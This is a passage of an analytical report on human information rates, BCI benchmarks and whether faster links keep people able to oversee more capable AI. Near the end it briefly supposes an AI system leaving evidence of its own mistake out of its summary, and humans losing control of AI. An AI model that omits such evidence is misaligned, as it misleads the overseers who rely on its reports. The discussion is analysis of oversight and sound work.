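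Cherry also had to memorise the cube, so memory might have limited the rate. In Speed Cards, competitors memorise a shuffled pack and cannot start recalling it until five minutes after they first see it. One record holder needed 12.74 seconds to learn which of 2²²⁶ possible orders the cards were in, a rate of 17.7 bits per second. Having to remember the order for minutes therefore did not lower the rate, although neither task measures perception without memory.

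The rates Zheng and Meister list range from about 5 bits per second, for memorising binary digits or pressing the key that matches a light, to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects. They centre roughly on 10 bits per second, though some tasks exceed it.

The cones in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second, since there are about 6 million of them and each can transmit about 270. Much of that never reaches the brain. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, which could carry at most 100 million bits per second at 50 spikes a second and 2 bits a spike. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites a lower estimate of 10 million, scaled up from recordings in guinea pigs. Even at 10 million bits per second, a person's eye sends the brain about a million times as much information as their behaviour conveys.

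### How context changes the rate of speech

Estimates of how fast speech conveys information differ by a factor of three. A study of 17 languages found a rate of 39 bits per second. *From "um" to "yeah"* (Bergey and DeDeo, 2024) found about 13 bits per second in recorded English conversations.

The estimates differ mostly in how much context they take into account. A word w that follows context C carries −log₂ p(w|C) bits, where p(w|C) is the probability a listener would assign to w after hearing C. If a listener who knows nothing about the conversation gives "protein" a 1 in 16,384 chance of being the next word, it carries 14 bits. If the speaker has just said "people should eat more fish because it provides healthy…", the listener might give "protein" a 1 in 8 chance, and it carries only 3 bits.

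Bergey and DeDeo used a language model to estimate these probabilities from more than half a minute of preceding talk. The average was 4.04 bits a word and 13.2 bits a second, though the rate varied widely from one stretch of talk to the next. This method gives the better measure of how much someone learns from following a conversation. But the figures describe relaxed chat, and the researchers warn that they are not a limit on what speech can convey.

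People may process information more slowly when making deliberate decisions than when speaking. *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* estimates that cognitive control, the process that keeps thought and action on a goal, has a capacity of 3 to 4 bits per second. A commander deciding whether to call off an attack probably works closer to that rate than to the 39 bits per second of speech.

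### The bit rate of a device

BCI researchers often calculate information rates with a formula popularised by the neurologist Jonathan Wolpaw and his colleagues:

B = log₂ N + P log₂ P + (1 − P) log₂ [(1 − P) / (N − 1)]

Here B is the number of bits per selection, N is the number of options and P is the probability that the device selects the one the user wanted. The first term is the number of bits each selection would convey if the device made no errors, and the other two subtract the information lost to errors. The formula assumes that the user is equally likely to want any of the options and that errors are spread evenly across the wrong ones. Multiplying B by the number of selections per second gives the information rate.

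Neuralink tests its implant with Webgrid, a game in which the user moves a cursor to a highlighted square and clicks on it. ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface* describes a grid of 30 by 30, so N is 900 and a perfect click conveys log₂ 900 = 9.8 bits. Someone who clicks once a second and gets 90 per cent right conveys:

9.81 − 0.14 − 1.31 = 8.4 bits per second

Webgrid handles mistakes more simply, by subtracting wrong clicks from right ones. With 54 right and 6 wrong in a minute, the same user would score 48 × 9.81 / 60 = 7.8.

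Neuralink says that able-bodied people using a mouse typically reach 8 to 10 bits per second, and that several of its participants have exceeded this range. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reports that one of them, Nick, passed 10 within his first week. This is the best evidence so far that an implant can match a healthy hand at any task. It doesn't yet show that an implant can beat one, because the best score at Neuralink is 17.1 bits per second, which takes about 100 correct clicks a minute on a 35-by-35 grid. Some participants also practise far more than an ordinary mouse user would, such as Noland Arbaugh, who plays Webgrid every day.

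Scores from different tests are hard to compare, even for the same device. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, a 2026 study of a BCI that needs no implant, reported only 4.8 to 6.4 bits per second for the mouse and 0.3 to 0.5 for the BCI on the same tasks.

A large grid also makes each click look more informative than it would be in ordinary use. Choosing one of six equally likely commands from a menu conveys log₂ 6 ≈ 2.6 bits, regardless of how many squares the cursor could have landed on.

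### Two hundred bits per second from a sheep

Paradromics, the implant company that DARPA funded under NESD, reports a much higher rate in animals. Perkins, Trumpis and colleagues (2025), in *Information transfer rate exceeds 200 bits/second*, implanted the company's device in the auditory cortex of sheep and played them rapid sequences of tones. A neural network identified each tone from activity recorded on 421 channels between 10 and 60 milliseconds after the tone began. The average rates were 201.9 bits per second in one sheep and 230.1 in another, nine to ten months after surgery.

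The researchers calculated mutual information, which is how much the decoder's answers reduced the uncertainty about the tones. The rate was highest, at 200 bits per second, with tones of about 10 milliseconds, or 100 tones a second. Each tone therefore yielded about 2 bits, enough to tell four equally likely tones apart without error.

Neuralink's participants had to find a target, move to it and decide when to click. The sheep did not have to do anything, because the auditory cortex responds to a tone whether or not the animal cares about it. Perkins and colleagues chose the task because it avoids the usual bottlenecks. In one demonstration, the researchers wrote a message, encoded it as tones, with five tones to a letter, and recovered the text from a sheep's brain.

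The benchmark described in the preprint *SONIC*, which involves playing tones to animals with Paradromics' implant, is a good test of hardware. It shows that the implant can pick up fast, detailed activity many months after surgery, and *SONIC* reports more than 100 bits per second with a delay of 11 milliseconds. Paradromics' *Think Fast* describes the device as 10 to 20 times faster than those in the BrainGate and Neuralink trials, but those trials measured what people did on purpose. In patients, Paradromics will place the implant in the motor cortex to decode speech. A fair comparison would have those patients play Webgrid, or would play the same tones to animals with each company's implant.

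The table shows who decided what each system would convey. The rate for the Davis speech implant is based on 56 words a minute at 1 bit per character, the same figure used for the typist, and is not adjusted for errors.

| System | Task | Who chose the content | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfingers | Pointing at targets | The test software | 0.3–0.5 |
| Davis speech implant | Daily conversation and work | The user | About 4.7 |
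| Fast typist | Copying a manuscript | The manuscript's writer | 10 |
| Neuralink implant | Webgrid | The test software | More than 10 for the fastest users |
| Paradromics implant in sheep | Hearing tones | The researchers | 202–230 |

### Whether behaviour understates the brain

The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski object that Zheng and Meister left out the unconscious control of movement. In Xie and Alanwar's summary of their argument, this control occupies most of the neurons in the brain and spinal cord and accounts for most of the information that passes through a person. Sauerbrei told The New York Times that counting the signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give "a vastly higher bit rate". But he found Zheng and Meister's case "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks and memories.

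Sauerbrei's objection does not change the estimate for the activities that matter most when working with an AI system, such as explaining a goal or judging a plan. The objection matters more for piloting, where a BCI might use the fast corrections the nervous system makes without conscious thought. But a healthy pilot's hands already benefit from those corrections, so the BCI would have to use them better than a joystick does.

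Paradromics also argues that the 10-bit figure misses most of what the brain does. Paradromics' *Why Brain Speed Doesn't Limit BCI Potential* takes 14 groups of joints, gives each ten possible positions and samples them ten times a second:

14 × log₂ 10 × 10 ≈ 465 bits per second

Joints move together, and a knee's current position largely determines where it will be a tenth of a second later. The calculation instead treats every joint as if it could jump to any position at any moment, which is the same mistake as treating every key on a keyboard as equally likely. The true figure must therefore be lower, though nobody has measured it.

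The company, which has a commercial interest in high-rate implants, is more persuasive about patients. It points out that a person who tells a robot to play golf can get the ball into the hole but misses the experience of playing. A paralysed person may reasonably want that experience back, even if a few spoken commands would be enough to complete the task.

In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Matt Angle, who runs Paradromics, also explains why a slow message might still need a fast implant. Angle compares the problem to a speed camera. A licence plate contains very little data, but a camera with eight pixels could not read it. Similarly, a decoder may need hundreds of channels to find one word among the brain's other activity. This is a good reason to build better implants, and it fits the speech trials, where extra electrodes reduced errors,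 but it does not mean that the person has more words to send.

Angle, who makes BCIs, concedes much of Zheng and Meister's case. He writes that their conclusions seem to undermine those stories of transcendence through BCIs that "assume humans are I/O-limited", meaning held back by how fast they can take in and send information.

Zheng and Meister use their estimate to predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second and that he could just use a telephone. In what they call the "Musk illusion", people feel they have far more to express because they could think any of a thousand things in the next second, and they mistake this for being able to think them all at once. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist who was not part of the study, said in Scientific American's *The Unbelievable Slowness of Thinking* that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to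 bypass" the limit.

He is right to say "may", because nobody knows what causes the limit, and that makes it hard to rule out a way around it. In The Transmitter's *Explaining 'the largest unexplained number in brain science'*, Meister says that neither the fingers nor the voice box is a tight bottleneck, and that he has found no good proposal for what is.

### What the user is willing to call their own

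In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (July 2026), Jiang, a biomedical engineer at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, distinguishes three meanings of "bandwidth": the capacity of the interface, the brain states a decoder can tell apart, and what a person confirms as their own expression. A gain in one does not guarantee an equal gain in the next.

Confirmation matters for speech decoders because they can pick up words the user does not mean to send. Someone about to answer a question may have several possible words active in the brain, including one they decide not to say. They may also be reading silently or remembering a conversation. A better implant would detect more of this activity, and so more unintended words. The user then has to select the right words or at least have a chance to stop the wrong ones.

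Reading speed gives a rough estimate of how much checking a decoder's output would slow a user down. Xie and Alanwar cite an average of 238 words a minute for reading non-fiction, compared with about 160 for speech. Even if a decoder instantly produced perfect sentences, a user who read each one before approving it could not exceed 238 words a minute, about one and a half times the speed of speech. A user who skipped the check could go faster, but the output might include words they did not intend.

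Jiang expects real gains from better interfaces, because they can bypass damaged nerves, reduce errors and predict what the user wants, which leaves fewer choices to make. He thinks these gains will shrink as the main delay becomes the time people need to form an intention and confirm it. He also acknowledges that existing measurements all come from people using their natural bodies, so experiments could still find a faster internal stream of plans or meanings.

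His account also explains how 10 bits per second can be enough for a rich life. Someone turning a Rubik's cube makes a few choices a second, while practised movements and touch handle the details. A short sentence can likewise convey a lot because the listener already knows the language and the situation.

### The bonobo with a perfect implant

In *Bandwidth Is Not the Bottleneck*, the neurologist Mijail Serruya argues from the structure of the brain that "a bonobo with a perfect Neuralink remains a bonobo." He points out that bonobos and humans have eyes, ears and hands of similar capability. The main differences are inside the brain, including humans' more developed prefrontal cortex and circuits for language.

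The comparison is a good argument against the idea that extra channels would make people cleverer. It is less decisive for a person working with an AI system, who already has a human brain and wants to exchange information with a machine that does some of the thinking. Serruya also overstates the similarity when he includes the voice, since language depended on changes to output as well as to thought. Xie and Alanwar note that other primates have at most a rudimentary ability to learn new sounds, which is why a bonobo trained to use symbols answered with a keyboard.

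Serruya adds that the properties of neurons limit the whole system to one or two hundred cycles a second. But the optic nerve, which has neurons of the same general kind, carries millions of bits per second by using a million fibres in parallel, so this limit alone does not hold people to 10 bits per second. Deliberate thought, by contrast, seems to handle one thing at a time. Zheng and Meister note that even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another. An implant could greatly increase a person's output if it let them pursue many lines of thought at once, but adding channels would not by itself make that possible.

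### Writing knowledge into the brain

People take in language somewhat faster than they produce it. Zheng and Meister put reading at 28 to 45 bits per second, based on how many letters the eyes cover in each pause. At the average reading speed of 238 words a minute, the rate is about 20 bits per second if each character carries 1 bit, the figure used for typing. Speed readers can reach 700 words a minute, but they understand less.

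A 100,000-word non-fiction book contains about 500,000 bits, at five bits per word, and takes seven hours to read. The eye can take in a page far faster than anyone can read it, but understanding and remembering the words takes time. If stimulation could deliver 200 bits per second, the rate Paradromics recorded from sheep, the whole book would arrive in about 42 minutes, but people would not necessarily understand or remember it any faster. Angle agrees that extra sensory input is "unlikely to raise our cognitive throughput".

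To be faster than reading, stimulation would therefore have to bypass the senses and directly change what a person knows. The brain's storage capacity is unlikely to be the obstacle. Zheng and Meister estimate that the connections between neurons could store up to 50 terabytes, while someone who learned 10 bits every second for 100 years would acquire less than 4 gigabytes.

Finding the code is the harder problem. English can be conveyed at 1 bit per character only because the reader already knows the language. Xie and Alanwar describe a word as an index into a shared codebook, with the content held by the receiver. Cochlear implants, which have given more than a million people some hearing, can use a natural code because the nerve fibres they stimulate lie in order of pitch. With 12 to 22 electrode contacts, they can convey speech as fast as it is spoken. Scientists know of no comparable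 map for facts about history or chemistry. DARPA's memory studies had to derive separate patterns for each patient, and those patterns only helped people remember pictures they were already looking at.

Skills are even harder to transfer. In Jiang's example, a pattern of brain activity copied from one pianist to another would have to fit the second pianist's hands, muscles, sense of touch and way of correcting mistakes. People develop that fit by practising with their own bodies. Stimulation might make practice more efficient, which was the aim of DARPA's nerve-stimulation programme, but Jiang thinks faster learning is still far from an instant upload. He deliberately leaves open whether an interface could write facts and abstract ideas, such as the contents of a textbook, into the brain.

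### An experiment that would separate the person from the link

People with spinal injuries who have long-term implants but can speak normally would be good volunteers, because researchers could compare how fast each person communicates through the implant with how fast they speak. The volunteers could also practise for months, which matters because speed takes time to develop, as it does for people learning to type at 120 words a minute.

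The volunteers would see a stream of random symbols and answer according to a rule that changed every few seconds, such as naming the symbol or naming its partner from a list they had learned. They would answer by voice in some sessions and through the implant in others. A language model could not fill in the answers because the symbols would be random, and the changing rule would keep the decoder from scoring well just by detecting which symbol the person had seen, as it did with the tones in sheep. On some trials, the volunteers would get a late signal to withhold their answer, and anything the device sent would count as an error.

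The researchers would then repeat the analysis with half the electrodes, then a quarter. If the link is the constraint, the rate should keep rising as they add electrodes back, and should well exceed the person's best rate by voice. If answers become more accurate but the rate levels off near the speed of speech, the constraint is in the person. A rate of 20 or 30 bits per second would be valuable to patients and might interest some healthy users, but it would still be tiny beside the terabits in Musk's comparison.

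Tests with random symbols can't show whether people can express ideas faster. To test this, a volunteer could describe one of 1,024 unfamiliar pictures until a stranger picked it out. A correct pick conveys 10 bits, whatever words the volunteer uses. Comparing how long this takes by voice and by implant would show whether a faster link also helps people convey meaning.

To test whether stimulation helps people take in information faster, researchers could have some groups learn invented facts by reading alone and others by reading with stimulation, all for the same length of time. Another group would need sham stimulation, so that neither its members nor the examiners knew who had received real stimulation. The exam should come at least a day later and use questions that require combining several facts, which someone who had only memorised the sentences would struggle to answer.

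## Whether a faster connection keeps people useful beside more capable AI

If healthy people could use a safe BCI to send a command as soon as they chose it, someone supervising an AI system would save the time now spent typing, speaking or pressing buttons. This would help only to the extent that those actions had been slowing the person down, and only while human judgement still improved on the system's.

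### Where the time goes in a supervised decision

A supervised decision has four stages. A person perceives what the AI system proposes, thinks about it and expresses a choice, and then the machine carries it out. A BCI that reads movement or speech speeds up only the expressing. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, gives the effect on the whole decision:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

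Here f is the share of the total time that the improved stage takes, and s is how many times faster that stage becomes.

Invented figures for a drone supervisor illustrate the law. Each decision takes 20 seconds: 6 to perceive the situation, 8 to think, 4 to type a short command and 2 for the machine to act. Expression, here the typing, takes a fifth of the time, so f is 0.2. A link that doubled the speed of expression would make the whole decision 1 / (0.8 + 0.1) = 1.11 times faster. An instant link would save all 4 seconds, reducing f/s to zero and giving a speedup of 1 / 0.8 = 1.25, the most any link could achieve.

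The gain is smaller still when an AI agent works alone for long periods. Someone might spend 2 minutes typing a request, wait 2 hours for the agent and spend 30 minutes checking the result. If they could convey the request instantly, the total would fall from 152 minutes to 150.

Paralysed people can gain far more, because expressing themselves takes up most of the time they spend on a task. If it takes 90 per cent of that time and an implant makes it eight times faster, as one did for the Davis participant, the whole task goes 4.7 times faster.

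The law treats the stages as separate and fixed. People often think while they talk, so removing the talking would save less than the formula predicts. A faster link might also change how they work, by letting them ask ten quick questions instead of one long one. Licklider's hours of preparation suggest that this could cut thinking time too. A small saving can also be decisive when there is a deadline, such as cutting a decision from 20 seconds to 16 when a missile will arrive in 18.

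### How long a fixed gain would last

The AI system also keeps improving after the person gets the implant. The blogger niplav argues in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment* that a BCI offers only a constant-factor advantage. If it makes people twice as good at supervising AI systems, the advantage is gone once those systems are twice as capable.

The same reasoning works for a gain of any size k. If AI ability doubles every T months, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/T) in t months. It cancels the gain when 2^(t/T) = k, which gives:

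t = T × log₂ k

One possible value for T is about seven months. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that the length of tasks AI systems could complete with a 50% success rate doubled about that often between 2023 and 2026. The table also uses three months, the doubling time that Jaffe and Sherburn found for efficiency in choosing AI experiments.

| Gain from the BCI | Lasts, if AI doubles every 7 months | Lasts, if AI doubles every 3 months |
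|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 2.3 months | 1 month |
| 2 times | 7 months | 3 months |
| 10 times | 23 months | 10 months |
| 1,000 times | 5.8 years | 2.5 years |

The calculation assumes that AI progress is steady, that the BCI never improves and that the supervisor gets no help from other AI systems. Even if the BCI improved at recent rates, the result would change little. The number of neurons researchers can record at once has doubled about every 7.4 years. At the seven-month pace, AI ability would double nearly 13 times in that period.

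The assumption that a single scale can measure both the AI system's ability and the difficulty of supervising it is harder to defend. A task that takes twice as long is not always twice as hard to check. People can accept a computer-verified proof of a thousand pages as readily as one of ten pages, but may need a day to find a clause hidden in a short contract. Some scales also don't support the arithmetic. Chess ratings predict who will win, but they have no true zero, so "twice as good at chess" and log₂ k have no definite meaning.

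If ability is a collection of separate skills, a BCI's advantage might vanish within months in some, such as programming, and last for years in others, such as judging what an allied government will tolerate. The constant-factor argument is therefore strongest against the hope of matching AI at everything, and weaker against a BCI that helps with one slow-changing part of oversight.

niplav also argues that most proposals for "merging" with AI amount to faster interaction. Someone at a keyboard can probably do whatever a person with a BCI could, such as rating an AI system's plans or inspecting its internal workings. If none of these methods makes the system safe, doing them faster won't help much. Among the possible benefits niplav lists are a larger working memory and the ability to follow an AI system's reasoning as it happens and spot a bad turn. After collecting the arguments, niplav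 valued BCI research for AI safety about 1.5 times as highly as before, but still preferred other approaches.

### Whether people improve on the AI system they work with

Nobody has tested whether a person linked to an AI system by a BCI beats that system alone, but researchers have run many such comparisons with ordinary screens and keyboards. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023.

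The researchers measured differences in performance using Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. People working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64. If scores follow a bell curve, that puts the average combination ahead of about 74 per cent of unaided people. But the combinations did worse by 0.23 than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

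The result depended heavily on which partner was stronger. When people were better than the AI, adding the AI improved on the people's performance by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding people lowered its performance by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from the same research team:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
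| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

People who are good at a task may also be good at judging when to trust the AI. In more than 95 per cent of the combinations of people and AI studied, a person made the final choice after seeing the AI's suggestion, much as a commander would.

The type of task also mattered. Human-AI combinations performed 0.27 worse than the better partner alone when people had to choose from a fixed set of options, as they would when approving or rejecting a target. They performed 0.19 better when people had to create something, although that gain could be due to chance.

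Most of the AI systems in those experiments were older and simpler than today's. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to search for studies and extract data. By 26 October 2026 it covered 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. Humans and AI together outperformed people alone by an effect size of 0.53, but did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.35. This shortfall looks larger than in the earlier analysis, but the margins of error overlap, so it may not have grown. Only 171 of the effect sizes came from experiments that had also tested the AI alone, and the researchers ran only small checks on their agents.

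Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. Dividing the work may not have caused the better results, since those experiments could differ in other ways, but it is a more promising lead than a faster connection. A faster connection helps people and AI divide the work only if slow communication had prevented them from doing so.

### Knowing when to overrule the machine

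Two 2026 studies looked at the kind of judgement that oversight requires, such as checking facts and detecting deception. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared people with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. The model got 68.9 per cent of the test questions right, and majority votes among people got 49.9 per cent. Using each side's stated confidence to choose between their answers raised the score to 69.3 per cent, 0.4 points above the model alone. People were right where the AI was wrong on 8.9 per cent of questions, but the AI was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, so its confidence did not help identify those questions.

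Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, chose 3,957 questions on which both people and AI made mistakes. Groups of three people got 62.5 per cent right, close to the 65.3 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. People were right and the model wrong on 12.7 per cent of questions, so always picking the right answer when either had it would have scored 78.0 per cent. None of the methods the researchers tried came close to that score on average. Across 260 combinations of dataset and method, even the best rule for choosing between the answers did 0.3 points worse than the better source alone.

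People were less useful as a check on the AI when they saw its suggestions. In one version, which showed them up to three candidate answers with reasons, their accuracy fell from 36.7 to 20.6 per cent on questions the model had got wrong, but rose on questions it had got right. In a test that involved judging an AI agent's plans, they recognised 81.2 per cent of the unsafe plans with help, compared with 89.7 per cent without it. The researchers did not design these comparisons to isolate cause and effect, and better assistance might avoid the problem. But a BCI that delivered an AI system's view before the user had formed their own could plausibly make the problem worse.

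There is still a good case for keeping people involved. Shi and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini tended to share more mistakes with each other than with people. A human checker may therefore catch mistakes that a second AI system would miss, which is useful if the organisation can work out when to listen to the person.

### Chess teams and the shrinking human share

Supporters of human-machine teams often cite chess. Garry Kasparov introduced "advanced chess" in 1998, the year after he lost to IBM's Deep Blue. Players analysed positions with chess programs but chose the moves themselves. Later "freestyle" events allowed teams of people and computers.

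In 2005 two amateurs using three computers defeated teams of strong grandmasters to win a freestyle chess tournament, according to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005). Their ratings were 1685 and 1398, far below master level. Kasparov concluded that a good way of working with computers could make up for weaker chess.

*Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, by the computer scientist Kenneth Regan, compares the play of freestyle teams from 2005 to 2008 with that of engines from the same period, using a later engine, Stockfish 4, to evaluate the moves. The teams took 85 of the top 100 places for matching Stockfish's moves, but did slightly worse than the engines when Regan ranked performances by the size of their errors. The teams therefore had an advantage on one measure, but it was less clear than the tournament stories suggest.

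Engines then became much stronger. In a large freestyle event in 2017, an engine playing alone came first and the best team with a human came third. Edwards (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, describes how wins became rare in games played by post or online, where the rules allow engines. Hans Berliner finished the fifth world correspondence championship with twelve more wins than losses. Jon Edwards won the 32nd with only two more wins than losses, and one of his wins came from an opponent's clerical error. Strong events now regularly end without a single win.

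All those draws show how rarely a person can add enough to win. They do not prove that the human players make their engines worse, since two strong engines would also draw most of their games. Correspondence players have days to consider a move, so a faster connection to the computer would not help them.

*Modeling the Centaur* (2024) suggests that some human advantage may remain even against a superhuman chess engine. It describes simulated teams of Leela, a very strong engine, and Maia, a program that imitates human play. Choosing the right partner for each move could in principle have improved play a great deal, but an expert could identify only a small part of that potential. As in the oversight studies, the difficulty was knowing whose judgement to use.

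*What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026) concludes from the chess research that people now add value by choosing and tuning engines rather than by choosing moves. Once an engine is far stronger than a person, someone who interferes with its moves has many chances to make them worse and few to improve them. People can still set the objective, select the tools and handle exceptions. This supports using people to govern AI systems more than to compete with them, though war, unlike chess, lacks fixed rules and an agreed goal.

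### Kitamura's model

*Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids* (Kitamura, 2025) uses a mathematical model to argue that BCIs alone cannot keep people competitive with AI. The model compares BCIs with brain organoids, pieces of lab-grown brain tissue that surgeons would one day add to a person's brain.

In the model, AI ability grows exponentially from a starting level A₀ at a rate r:

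A(t) = A₀e^(rt)

A BCI can add unlimited computing power outside the head. But Kitamura assumes that any thinking that determines whether a person has validly consented must happen in that person's brain. If H is the brain's capacity and F is the flow of information between brain and machine, the capacity for valid consent is:

C = g(H, F), with F ≤ H

The brain has to manage the flow, so F can never exceed H. Because g rises with both quantities, C can never exceed the fixed value g(H, H). An exponential curve eventually passes any fixed ceiling, so AI must overtake the person with a BCI. This is the constant-factor argument again, but here the gain is fixed because of consent.

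The ceiling does not apply to organoids, because Kitamura counts the new tissue as part of the person's brain and assumes it can grow without limit. Larger organoids carry a greater risk of changing who the person is, so Kitamura favours combining a smaller organoid with a BCI.

The model's result depends almost entirely on its assumptions. If a machine could take part in valid consent, the model would put no limit on BCIs. If organoids could reach only a certain size, exponentially improving AI would soon overtake them too. If ability grew in proportion to brain tissue and AI ability doubled every seven months, keeping pace for five years would require about 380 brains' worth of tissue, or roughly half a tonne. Kitamura acknowledges that future work should consider how fast the augmentation technologies could improve.

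The assumption about consent reflects a real problem, since a decision a machine has made for someone is not their own. However, valid consent does not require a person to match the machine's ability. Patients can consent to an operation they could not perform, as long as they understand its purpose, risks and alternatives. People who want authority over AI need explanations they can understand and trust, and the model does not show that such explanations become impossible at any particular level of AI ability.

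### Bostrom's objections and the case for upgrading people

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom thought BCIs were unlikely to raise people far above ordinary human intelligence. Implants carry surgical risks, he argued, while healthy people can get most of the same benefits from devices outside the body. The eyes already deliver information to the brain very quickly, so the harder problem is making sense of it. To speed that up, engineers would have to upgrade almost the whole brain, which would amount to building an artificial intelligence.

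Bostrom also doubted that people could exchange thoughts directly, because each brain develops its own way of representing ideas. DARPA's memory experiments later ran into this difficulty. He accepted that a brain might gradually learn to use a permanent implant, as an infant's does with signals from the eyes and ears. niplav points out that Bostrom's chapter is about reaching superintelligence, so it leaves open whether BCIs could make AI systems safer.

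The entrepreneur Jed McCaleb makes the opposite case in *We have to Upgrade* (2023). He expects human-level AI to arrive whatever people do, and thinks unenhanced people would soon lose control of it. He argues that even if developers made AI obedient, people would lack the wisdom to handle so much power. He concludes that people must become superintelligent themselves, and sees BCIs as a step towards that.

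McCaleb estimated in 2023 that upgrading people would take about 15 years and that humans would keep control of AI for about 6, although he called the uncertainty very large. He accepted that the upgrades were on course to come too late, but hoped that more research money, help from AI and slower AI development would close the nine-year gap.

Several people who replied to him doubted that even 15 years would be enough. One pointed out that a method already working in chimpanzees might take that long to reach people, and that no such method exists. Another had left a neuroscience PhD because AI was advancing faster than human enhancement, and thought extra effort would achieve more by delaying the loss of control than by speeding up enhancement.

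Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term effects of AI, gave a more useful reason to want modest gains. Shulman (2023) wrote in *Comment on 'We have to upgrade'* that the available enhancements would let people keep up with advanced AI for a few weeks or months at most, and that their value would come mainly from "making better initial decisions, like successfully aligning early AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI with broad human-level ability). A brief advantage can have lasting effects if people use it to make a decision that is hard to reverse, such as how to train the first very capable systems or what limits to put on them.

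This is the best answer to the constant-factor argument, which is only about how long the advantage lasts. But the BCI has to arrive before the decision, and companies and governments are making such decisions now, when no enhancing BCI is available to healthy people. Shulman also thought that human thinking speed was a tighter limit than communication. niplav adds that the engineers who make AI more powerful could use the same BCIs, so enhancement might speed up the danger as much as the remedy.

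### Cheaper ways to keep authority

The drone supervisor's 20-second decision is also a way to compare BCIs with ordinary tools. People speak about three times as fast as they type, so speaking the command would take about 1.3 seconds instead of the 4 seconds it took to type. The table is also based on the assumption that a good AI summary halves the 6 seconds spent perceiving.

| Change | Time per decision | Speedup |
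|---|---|---|
| None | 20 seconds | 1 |
| Speech replaces typing | 17.3 seconds | 1.16 |
| An AI summary halves perceiving time | 17 seconds | 1.18 |
| A BCI makes expression instant | 16 seconds | 1.25 |
| Speech and an AI summary together | 14.3 seconds | 1.40 |
| A BCI makes perceiving and expression instant | 10 seconds | 2 |

On these assumptions, a microphone and a summary together save more time than a perfect output link, and neither requires an implant. Only a BCI that also replaced the senses would do better, and no existing device can do that.

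An AI system that is making a mistake may leave the evidence of it out of its own summary. Having a separate system write the summary would help, but less so if AI models tend to make the same mistakes. Supervisors could record their own view of the raw evidence before seeing the AI's answer, at least for a sample of decisions. That would use up some of the time saved, but it might preserve the independent judgement that people lost in Shi's experiments.

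Organisations could also deploy AI more slowly instead of speeding up people's connection to it. They could hold every irreversible action for a minute unless a person approved it sooner, giving the supervisor 60 more seconds to think, compared with the 4 that an instant link would free. They could also keep a new system on low-stakes work until people had learned how it fails. Delay is harder to accept in combat because, as Frank Kendall worried, enemy robots would not wait. Commanders would therefore have to set limits in advance on where a weapon may operate and what it may attack. Delay is much easier to accept in most other uses of AI, where no enemy is trying to act first.

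### DARPA's human-AI teams without neural links

DARPA has also worked on human-AI teams that need no connection to the brain. Its *Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams* describes ASIST, a programme to build AI with the basic social skills that teamwork requires. People in good teams form a shared picture of their surroundings, equipment and plans, and work out what their teammates are trying to do. An AI system that could do the same might need fewer commands, so any link between it and a person would have to carry less information.

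Eric Davis, a DARPA programme manager, calls current AI "the perpetual junior colleague". According to ClearanceJobs, a defence careers site, he warned that a poorly integrated AI teammate can add to people's workload in a crisis because they have to monitor it and compensate for its failings. He also said that AI systems with some emotional skill had outperformed more accurate ones because people worked better with them. ClearanceJobs does not name the research, so it is hard to know how widely that finding applies.

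DARPA's *Exploratory Models of Human-AI Teams* describes a newer effort, EMHAT, that tests human-AI teams in simulation. It uses generative AI to create "digital twins", simulated teammates with varied human behaviour, which work with AI systems on tasks that resemble military operations. Researchers then measure how many tasks the team completes compared with a baseline, and how the AI adapts to its simulated partners.

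DARPA's *Exploratory Models of Human-AI Teams (EMHAT)* (2024) set out a small programme of two nine-month phases, worth up to $600,000 and $400,000 per award. By comparison, two of the N3 teams had each reported awards of at least $18 million.

Simulation lets researchers try thousands of team arrangements cheaply, but the digital twins of team members must make the mistakes that real people make. Nguyen's *Exploratory Models of Human-AI Teams* (2024), which has the same title as the programme, reports preliminary simulations of how trust develops and compares how well different language models reproduce human behaviour. *Simulating Teams with LLM Agents* (2025), which DARPA partly funded, also uses language models to stand in for team members. A simulated supervisor built from a language model might share the blind spots of the AI system it supervises and so miss errors that a human could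 catch.

DARPA's programme page for EMHAT does not include results or state the baseline. If the baseline is people working alone, a human-AI team could look successful while doing worse than the AI system alone, as happened with the fake hotel reviews.

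## What happens when an AI system can read and write brain activity

The software that turns brain signals into words is an AI system, so a closer link to AI also gives the AI more access to the person. The main risk of an implant that only records is what the system can infer, but if the implant also stimulates the brain, the system could change what the person feels or decides.

### The decoder is an AI system

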